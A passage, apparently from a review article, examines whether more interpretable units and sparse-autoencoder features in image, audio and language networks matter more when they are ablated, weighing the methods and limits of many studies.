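Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, estimated how far image classifiers depart from that arrangement. They learned directions in many layers of a ResNet50 and a VGG16, both trained on ImageNet, and scored how closely each direction d followed a single unit:

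alignment = (√p − |d|₁ / |d|₂) / (√p − 1)

Here p is the number of units in the layer, |d|₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and |d|₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score is 1 for a direction that uses only one unit and 0 for one that weights all units equally. The averages were 0.45 for VGG16 and 0.40 for ResNet50. In a layer of 512 units, a direction that used about 166 units equally would score 0.45, and one that used about 195 equally would score 0.40.

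These numbers probably overstate the spread. Colin and colleagues learned only ten directions at a time, from 300 pictures, so those ten had to account for every unit the pictures activated. The difference between the networks is more informative because the method was the same for both. It suggests that ablating a unit comes closer to removing a single feature in VGG16, the architecture used for the 2020 results, than in ResNet50.

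### Choosing units by what they contribute

Melander and colleagues, whose ablations of black widow spiders in ResNet-50 appeared earlier, replaced activations with contributions. In its simplest form, a unit's contribution to a class score y is its activation h multiplied by the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with h:

contribution = h × ∂y/∂h

A unit with an activation of 8 and a gradient of 0 contributes nothing. A unit with an activation of 2 and a gradient of −3 contributes 2 × −3 = −6, so it counts against the class despite being active. Doubling a unit's activations and halving the next layer's weights on it leaves its contribution unchanged, so activation size is an imperfect control.

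For their main results, Melander and colleagues used integrated gradients, averaging the gradient over ten steps so that the contributions add up to the score. They then summed each unit's contributions over all positions in its feature map. At every depth, the contributions were concentrated in fewer units than the activations were, and this concentration increased with depth. In early layers, units that raised the score strongly at some positions tended to lower it strongly at others, but this tendency weakened in later layers.

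Melander and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of units, which they call modes. Each mode is a list of weights over units. Modes built from contributions followed ImageNet classes more closely than single units did, although the autoencoder was not given the class labels. In the ablation experiment, they used a mode's weights to choose units and then ablated those units entirely, rather than removing the mode as a direction. Any other class that shared a chosen unit therefore lost all of that unit's output. The experiment tests the removal of groups of units, and leaves open whether it would be better to remove directions.

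To compare ways of choosing units, they ablated a growing share of them and plotted accuracy on the target class and on a random other class. A good choice produces a wide gap between the two curves. With modes built from contributions, they could eliminate accuracy on the target class by ablating fewer units than with modes built from activations. The main comparison does not include units ranked individually by their contribution to the class, so it shows the advantage of contributions over activations but provides less evidence about the advantage of grouping.

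In the vision transformer, Melander and colleagues treated each image patch as a position and each hidden dimension as a unit, and examined three kinds of layer. Contributions were again more concentrated than activations and a better guide to what to ablate. The researchers suspect that summing over positions weakened the ablations in this model. A convolutional filter detects the same pattern at every position, so it makes sense to add up its values across positions, but a transformer has no built-in rule that a unit must represent the same pattern everywhere.

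### Removing a learned feature

A sparse autoencoder can also supply directions to remove. It learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, usually more than the layer has units, and rebuilds the layer's activations h from a few of them at a time:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + a constant

Each f is the strength of one feature, and most are zero for any given input. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) made the method well known. It reported that these features scored higher for interpretability than the layer's own coordinates, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions.

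The cleanest way to ablate feature i is to subtract f_i d_i from h and run the later layers on the result. This leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place, so the change in the output comes only from removing the feature. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses this method in an image network.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared features with neurons in Gemma-2, a family of language models, in *The Knowledge Microscope*. They asked the models for facts, such as which continent Somalia is in. Ablating the single most active feature lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 60% in relative terms, roughly three times as much as ablating a single neuron. They also scored interpretability as the correlation between a unit's real activations and those that another language model predicted after seeing examples. Features scored about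 0.6, roughly four times as high as neurons.

Chen, Cao and colleagues ablated neurons and features differently, so their result is weaker evidence than it seems for the link Bau and colleagues found between interpretability and importance. They set neurons to zero directly. To remove a feature, they replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, minus that feature, and compared the result with the untouched model. The measured damage therefore includes any harm from imperfect reconstruction, which would occur even if they had removed no feature. The threefold gap may be partly or largely real, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it comes from the features.

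The strongest features also came from a different place in the model than the neurons. Removing features from the same place as the neurons still did more damage than removing the neurons, but the same problem with rebuilding affects that comparison.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defends neurons as a unit for studying language models. It argues that a circuit, the set of components that carries out a task, can consist of few neurons. It says that researchers prefer sparse dictionaries because they believe neurons are uninterpretable, and notes that methods trained with labels often outperform those dictionaries.

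Evidence from image classifiers is more limited. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined eight selected features in an aircraft classifier and accounted for the effect of the autoencoder's reconstruction.

| What the researchers suppressed | Average fall in the score of the correct class |
|---|---|
| The feature at its most active position | 0.007 |
| The feature at all positions | 0.098 |
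| A random feature at all positions | about 0 |

Ablating the selected features had more effect than ablating random ones, but it never changed the predicted class, so accuracy did not drop. Blurring parts of the image had a much larger effect. The researchers conclude that the features mark regions relevant to the prediction, while the classifier's evidence is spread over several features and positions. Eight features are too few to support a general rule, but they show that a learned feature can be as dispensable as a single unit.

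*SALVE* (2025) suppressed the dominant feature of a class by increasing amounts and recorded accuracy on each class. Some classes were more sensitive than others. These differences persisted across autoencoders trained from different random starting points, even though the autoencoders learned different sets of features. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to the classifier and partly to the particular features. The result roughly parallels, for learned features, Zhou and colleagues' finding that single units matter greatly to some classes.

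### Do the more interpretable directions matter more?

Colin and colleagues come closest to asking this question in image classifiers. They selected 80 units in each network and paired each with one learned direction, taken from the pictures that most activated the unit. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated the unit or the direction, then chose which of two new pictures also did. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the experiments below, the contrasting pictures came from similar categories where possible, so participants couldn't succeed just by telling, say, monkeys from vehicles.

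| Network | Correct choices, units | Correct choices, directions | Difference in importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% | none detected |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% | directions slightly more important |

Colin and colleagues found that directions were easier to interpret than single units, especially in deeper layers, but barely differed in importance. They measured importance by multiplying activations by gradients, much as Melander and colleagues did in the simplest version of their method, and did not ablate anything. In ResNet50, interpretability rose by nine points with no detectable gain in importance, which weakens the idea that interpretability itself makes a part more important.

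This finding does not refute the 2020 result, which compared units within one layer. Each direction came from the same pictures as its unit, so the pair probably had similar roles in the network. The more interpretable directions could still be more important than the other directions.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) tested whether the directions, or features, that a dictionary learns from GPT-2-small are clearer when it is trained to preserve the model's output rather than only to rebuild a layer's activations. The answer depended on which dictionaries were compared. When the two kinds used a similar number of features at a time, their automated interpretability scores did not differ. When the two kinds raised the model's loss by a similar amount, those trained to preserve the output scored higher in two layers.

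Such comparisons need care when they use automated interpretability scores, because these scores do not distinguish trained language models from random ones (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). A direction can therefore score well without reflecting anything the model learned. This also limits what we can conclude from the scores in *The Knowledge Microscope*.

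None of these experiments repeats the 2020 count with learned directions, and the count would be harder to interpret if one did. In that count, each of the 512 units ranked in the top four for an average of 2.9 classes. With a dictionary four times as large as the layer, the average would be 0.7. A larger dictionary can also split one feature into several, so that a direction for dogs, useful for many classes, becomes a set of directions for breeds, each useful for one. The number of classes a direction is useful for would then depend partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

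The random starting point of the autoencoder matters as well. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* sets out a check for this. The researchers ablate a feature, then ablate its closest match in an autoencoder trained from another starting point, and compare the changes in the network's output. The match passes if

(size of the difference between the two changes)² / (size of the first change)² ≤ 0.25

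A matched ablation only just passes if it changes the output in the same direction but by half as much. The second autoencoder may have split the feature, so the check also includes replacements built from several of its features. The accuracy drops from ablating a learned feature should pass the same kind of check before anyone compares them with the feature's interpretability. Otherwise, the measured importance may be a property of one autoencoder and not of the classifier.

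## Tests in audio, language, self-supervised and generative networks

The dispute about interpretable units began with image classifiers trained on labelled pictures, and most of the evidence still comes from them. Researchers have since run similar ablations on audio and language networks, on image networks trained without labels, and on networks that generate images. Some researchers first measure the damage from ablating units, while others first identify the concepts that units match.

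### Damage first or label first

In the ski resort experiment, Bau and colleagues found the units whose removal did the most damage and then read the labels of those units. A researcher can also choose units by their labels, remove them and measure the damage.

Finding labels on the units whose removal does the most damage does not show that labelled units matter more, because labels may be just as common in the rest of the layer. For example, two layers of 500 units could each have labels on 16 of their 20 most damaging units but differ in how many of the other 480 have labels.

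| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Units with labels | 200 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Labelled units among the 20 most damaging | 16 | 16 |
| Chance that a labelled unit is among the 20 | 8% | 4% |
| Chance that an unlabelled unit is among the 20 | 1.3% | 4% |

Labelled units are six times as likely as unlabelled ones to be among the most damaging in the first layer, but no more likely in the second. A researcher who reads only the labels of the top 20 units cannot tell the two layers apart. Comparing the damage from removing labelled units with the damage from removing unlabelled ones would show the difference directly. Bau and colleagues also avoid the problem when they count the classes that each unit serves, because they score every unit in the layer for both importance and IoU.

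Researchers who choose units by their labels usually compare them with random units. Random units may fire less often or less strongly, and Hayne and colleagues found that activation size affects how much damage ablation does. So if ablating labelled units does more damage, their interpretability may not be the cause.

### Neurons for music genres and emotions

*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (February 2026) starts from labels. It studies a transformer trained without class labels to predict hidden parts of sound recordings. The network has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total.

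For each neuron and each class c, the researchers calculated P_c, the share of the class's recordings for which the neuron's activation was above zero. They then measured how evenly the neuron's activity was spread over the classes:

entropy = −Σ Q_c log(Q_c), where Q_c = P_c / (sum of P over all classes)

If there are ten music genres, a neuron that fires equally often for all of them has an entropy of log 10, or about 2.30. A neuron that fires for half of the classical recordings, half of the jazz recordings and nothing else has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. A neuron that fires for only one genre has an entropy of 0.

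A neuron that fires for 1% of classical recordings and for no others also has an entropy of 0, so selecting by low entropy alone would include many neurons that rarely fire. The researchers therefore discarded the 5% of neurons with the least activity and kept those with the lowest entropy, usually the lowest 1%. They assigned a neuron to a class only if its activation probability for that class was in the top 5%.

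The researchers ablated 26 neurons that classical music and jazz shared in GTZAN, a collection of 1,000 music recordings in ten genres. They also ablated 22 neurons that anger and happiness shared in CREMA-D, a collection of 7,438 recordings of actors speaking with different emotions. For comparison, they ablated the same number of random neurons.

On CREMA-D, ablating the 22 neurons reduced accuracy on anger and happiness but had little effect on the other emotions. Ablating the random neurons had smaller effects, scattered across the emotions. One would expect this pattern if the selected neurons helped to recognise the two emotions they responded to.

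The result for music is harder to interpret. Ablating the 26 neurons improved accuracy on country and pop, while ablating random neurons had no effect. The researchers report no loss of accuracy on classical music or jazz, which the intact network had classified perfectly. They suggest that the network had misclassified some country and pop recordings because it relied too heavily on these neurons. If so, the neurons influenced the network's answers, but the network did not need them to recognise the two genres that activated them most.

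Removing the 26 neurons had an effect even though they make up only 0.07% of the network. But the selection also favoured neurons that fire often, and a random group probably contains many that rarely do. A stricter control would use neurons that fire just as often but for every class.

The class labels may also misdescribe what the tested neurons detect, because a neuron that favours a particular class may respond to an acoustic feature that no class name describes. When the researchers compared two collections of everyday sounds, the neurons for coughs in one overlapped more with the neurons for dogs in the other than with those for coughing. Neurons for trains overlapped more with those for wind, probably because train recordings often contain wind noise.

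### Neurons for grammar and meaning

In language, both designs can be used on a single network. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, ranked about 2,000 neurons of a translation network in two ways. They used LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time and carry information forward from each word to the next.

For the first ranking, they trained a linear classifier to predict a property of each word, such as its part of speech, from the activations of all the neurons. They then ranked the neurons by their weights in this classifier, largest first. Some of the top neurons were easy to interpret. One responded most strongly to the names of months, another to words of negation such as "no" and "neither", and a third to numbers.

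The second ranking did not use linguistic labels. Dalvi and colleagues trained three translation networks on different texts and scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another network:

score of neuron j = the largest correlation between j and any neuron k in a different network

Researchers assumed that independently trained networks would share the neurons most important to translation. Ablations supported this. Removing the 50 neurons ranked highest on this basis lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. Removing the 50 ranked lowest reduced it by only 0.5 points.

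Dalvi and colleagues then removed neurons in order of the linguistic rankings. This did more damage than starting from the bottom of the cross-network ranking but less than starting from the top. Removing neurons selected for word meaning did slightly more damage than removing neurons selected for part of speech.

This is weak support for the view that interpretable units matter more. The neurons at the bottom of the cross-network ranking are unusually unimportant, so removing other neurons can do more damage even if those neurons are not especially important. The comparison also does not include removing neurons in random order, which would presumably do an intermediate amount of damage too.

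The evidence looks more favourable when one first identifies the important neurons and then examines what they do. Several neurons near the top of the cross-network ranking tracked a word's position in the sentence, and others responded to conjunctions, determiners such as "the", or punctuation. Important neurons in this network were often interpretable, but the neurons that Dalvi and colleagues had chosen for their linguistic properties were not the most important.

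Dalvi and colleagues also counted how many of the top neurons made up a quarter of the linear classifier's total weight for each property. A couple were enough for month names, while nouns, verbs and adjectives each needed several dozen. Removing one neuron is therefore likely to reveal more about how the network handles months than about how it handles verbs.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM language model on about 86 million Amazon reviews and found a neuron in it that closely tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest tested how much a sentiment classifier depended on this neuron in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019).

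They ran the language model over each review and recorded its neurons' values at the end of the text. They then trained a simple classifier to predict sentiment from all of these values, all except the sentiment neuron's, or the sentiment neuron's alone.

| Reviews | All neurons | Without the sentiment neuron | Only the sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
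| Rotten Tomatoes, short reviews | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB, full-length reviews | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Leaving out the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points and raised it by 0.11 points in one collection. Donnelly and Roegiest take the rise as a sign that the neuron can hinder classification, but in a test set of 2,000 reviews it would mean about two more reviews classified correctly.

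On IMDB, however, the neuron alone came within a percentage point of the accuracy achieved with all the neurons. It was therefore a good source of information about sentiment, though the classifier could easily do without it.

Some other single neurons predicted sentiment about as well as the sentiment neuron, and classifiers trained on 100 random neurons usually did better than it. The second comparison is uneven because it sets 100 neurons against one, but it still shows that other neurons carried information about sentiment.

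### Why the two language results differ

Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after each removal, while Dalvi and colleagues left the translation network's weights unchanged. Another experiment by Dalvi and colleagues shows how much retraining can matter. They kept only the top or bottom 10% of neurons in their ranking for English parts of speech and measured the linear classifier's accuracy on that task with and without retraining. With all the neurons, accuracy was 93.5%.

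| Neurons kept | Without retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

Without retraining, the top neurons led the bottom neurons by 54 points. Retraining reduced the lead to 8.5 points, because the bottom neurons also carried a good deal of information that the classifier could learn to use.

The results for the sentiment neuron belong in the right-hand column. They show that other neurons could supply the information, but they don't rule out that a classifier trained on all the neurons used this one. That classifier gave the sentiment neuron a large weight, so setting the neuron to zero without retraining would probably have lowered accuracy further. Donnelly and Roegiest say their finding agrees with the 2018 result of Morcos and colleagues, but Morcos and colleagues did not retrain their networks, so the two experiments address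 different questions.

The studies also differ in the number of neurons removed. Donnelly and Roegiest removed only one, and redundancy in the network can easily hide the effect of losing a single neuron. The largest losses in translation quality came from removing 50 at once.

The effect of removing a neuron also depends on where it is removed. Donnelly and Roegiest left the sentiment neuron out of the classifier's input, after the language model had finished processing the review. In an LSTM, each neuron's output at one word can influence the other neurons at the next word, so the remaining neurons may have carried some sentiment information from the sentiment neuron. To test whether the language model relied on the sentiment neuron, a researcher would have to switch it off while the model was processing the review.

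How much one neuron stands out also depends on which of its values the classifier uses. When Donnelly and Roegiest averaged each neuron's values over the whole review instead of using only the final values, the classifier gave large weights to more neurons and was less affected by a misleading word. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of the Stanford test sentences reduced accuracy to 52% with final values, but accuracy stayed at 89% with averages.

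### Training neurons to be easier to explain

Ablation can also be part of training. Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, added gates to a small language model trained on simple children's stories. For each input, the gates scored the neurons and attention heads, kept the k highest-scoring components and switched off the rest.

A hard choice between on and off is not differentiable, so Ferrao and colleagues used smooth weights when they calculated the updates:

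w_i = exp(x_i / T) / Σ_j exp(x_j / T)

Here x_i is the score of component i, and T is the difference between the k-th highest score and the next one down. (Their formula also subtracts a threshold from every score, but this cancels out.) The training loss was the sum of the model's loss with the gates working and its loss without them. After training, they removed the gates, which left an ordinary transformer.

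With the gates, the model learns which components to keep for each input. This encourages the components to specialise, unlike dropout, which encourages a network to copy information across units.

Ferrao and colleagues, much like Chen, Cao and colleagues, scored interpretability by how well another language model could predict each neuron's activations. The mean score was 0.46 for a version with k set to 2 and 0.41 for a model trained in the ordinary way.

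The circuit for identifying who receives something in a sentence also shrank from 79 connections to 30. But the model became worse at predicting the next word. Its perplexity, which measures this error, rose from 5.73 to 6.66. The other versions had perplexities 13% to 22% higher than the ordinary model's.

This experiment shows that training can make neurons somewhat easier to explain, with a moderate downside. Ferrao and colleagues did not compare each neuron's score with the harm from removing it, so we can't conclude that the easily explained neurons matter more. The explanation scores come from one small model, and the gain of 0.05 is modest given that scores of this kind can be similar for trained and random networks.

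### Image networks that learn without labels

Prince and colleagues silenced face, body, scene and word units in an AlexNet trained without class names. Training rewarded the network for giving two altered versions of each picture similar outputs, and for making the different dimensions of the output carry different information. If selective units mattered only because training rewards a network for naming classes, ablating them should have less specific effects in this network than in a classifier.

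The network could not label images after this training, so Prince and colleagues added a linear classifier and trained it on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The labels therefore affected how the classifier used the units, but not the units themselves. A classification counted as correct if the right class was among the classifier's five highest-scoring classes, and average accuracy before any ablation was 61.5%.

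Silencing the face units lowered accuracy by an average of 53.2 points on the ten classes with the largest losses. Silencing the scene units raised accuracy on the same ten classes by 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues used one set of images to find the ten classes and another to measure the losses, so chance does not explain the difference.

ImageNet has no class for faces. The classes hurt most by silencing the face units included several dog breeds and objects that often appear with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Silencing the word units hurt the recognition of insects, padlocks and wallets. The names "face" and "word" describe the pictures that Prince and colleagues used to find the units, which evidently contribute to a wider range of classes than the names suggest.

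Classes that activated a group more strongly before the ablation tended to lose more accuracy when that group was silenced. The correlation between a class's activation and its change in accuracy averaged −0.57, so activation accounted for about a third of the variation between classes. For random groups of the same size, the correlation was close to zero.

This control shows that the damage from silencing similar units depends on what those units respond to, but not whether silencing selective units does more total damage than silencing unselective ones.

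Prince and colleagues also silenced large groups of units. Each group spanned the whole network, and units selective for one of the four categories made up 35.7% of a late layer. But the pattern does not depend on removing a large part of the network. The correlation was still −0.54 when they silenced only the 1% of units in each layer that were most selective for faces.

In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, Janini and Cichy (2026) provide further evidence that such units can form without labels. They found face-selective and scene-selective units in self-supervised networks and compared their responses with those of the corresponding human brain regions. The units reproduced most of the regions' known preferences, including those for animate things, curved shapes and objects of a certain size. The comparison covers what the units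 respond to, not how much a network depends on them.

### Filters that face recognition needs

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, studied a VGG16 trained on labelled examples to recognise both faces and objects. Miao (2025), who later lesioned and retrained the network, reports that its training covered 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object.

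Dobs and colleagues defined "face filters" as the 20% of filters in the last convolutional layer whose removal most impaired face recognition, and "object filters" as the 20% whose removal most impaired object recognition. They report functional specialisation for faces and objects, and to varying degrees for other visual categories. They attribute this specialisation to training alone, since the network's design did not provide separate parts for the two tasks.

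A face filter here is one that face recognition needs. It may not respond more to faces than to objects, and people may not be able to tell what it detects. The result shows that different tasks can depend on different filters, but to connect this with interpretability, researchers also have to score the filters by their responses. Lado (2025) set out to compare various measures of face selectivity with the effects of lesions in the same network.

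### Removing trees from generated pictures

Bau and colleagues chose units by how well they matched a concept. They studied a generator, a network that turns random numbers into a picture, trained to produce outdoor scenes with churches. They applied network dissection to its pictures and ranked the 512 units in one layer by their IoU with trees.

Removing the 20 units that best matched trees, about 4% of the layer, reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. Buildings and other objects stayed the same. Where a tree had hidden part of a building, the new picture showed walls and windows. Almost half the tree pixels remained, so other units must also have helped to produce trees.

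Bau and colleagues also forced 20 door units to a high activation at chosen places in a picture. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there had been a window, but almost never in trees or in the sky. The same units produced doors of different sizes and styles to suit the building. A unit's effect therefore depends on what the rest of the network is producing around it.

These are good tests of whether the labels describe what a generator's units do. They are only indirect evidence about classifiers, because a classifier's units respond to an image rather than help produce it.

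In a classifier, IoU concerns what activates a unit and ablation concerns the unit's effect on the answer, so the two can disagree. In a generator, the unit is active before the picture exists and helps produce it. IoU compares the unit's activation with the finished picture, and ablation measures how the picture changes when the unit is ablated. Both concern the unit's output, so they are likely to agree more closely than in a classifier. They can still disagree, because a unit could be active wherever trees appear without helping to produce them.

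Bau and colleagues also measured a different kind of damage from a loss of classification accuracy. They counted tree pixels, so they measured the loss of the same concept they had used to choose the units. A classifier that lost its tree units might still recognise parks from their lawns and benches, with little change in accuracy. The article's main text also gives no figure for removing 20 units that match no concept well. Without that figure, readers can't compare the importance of labelled and unlabelled units, even within the generator.
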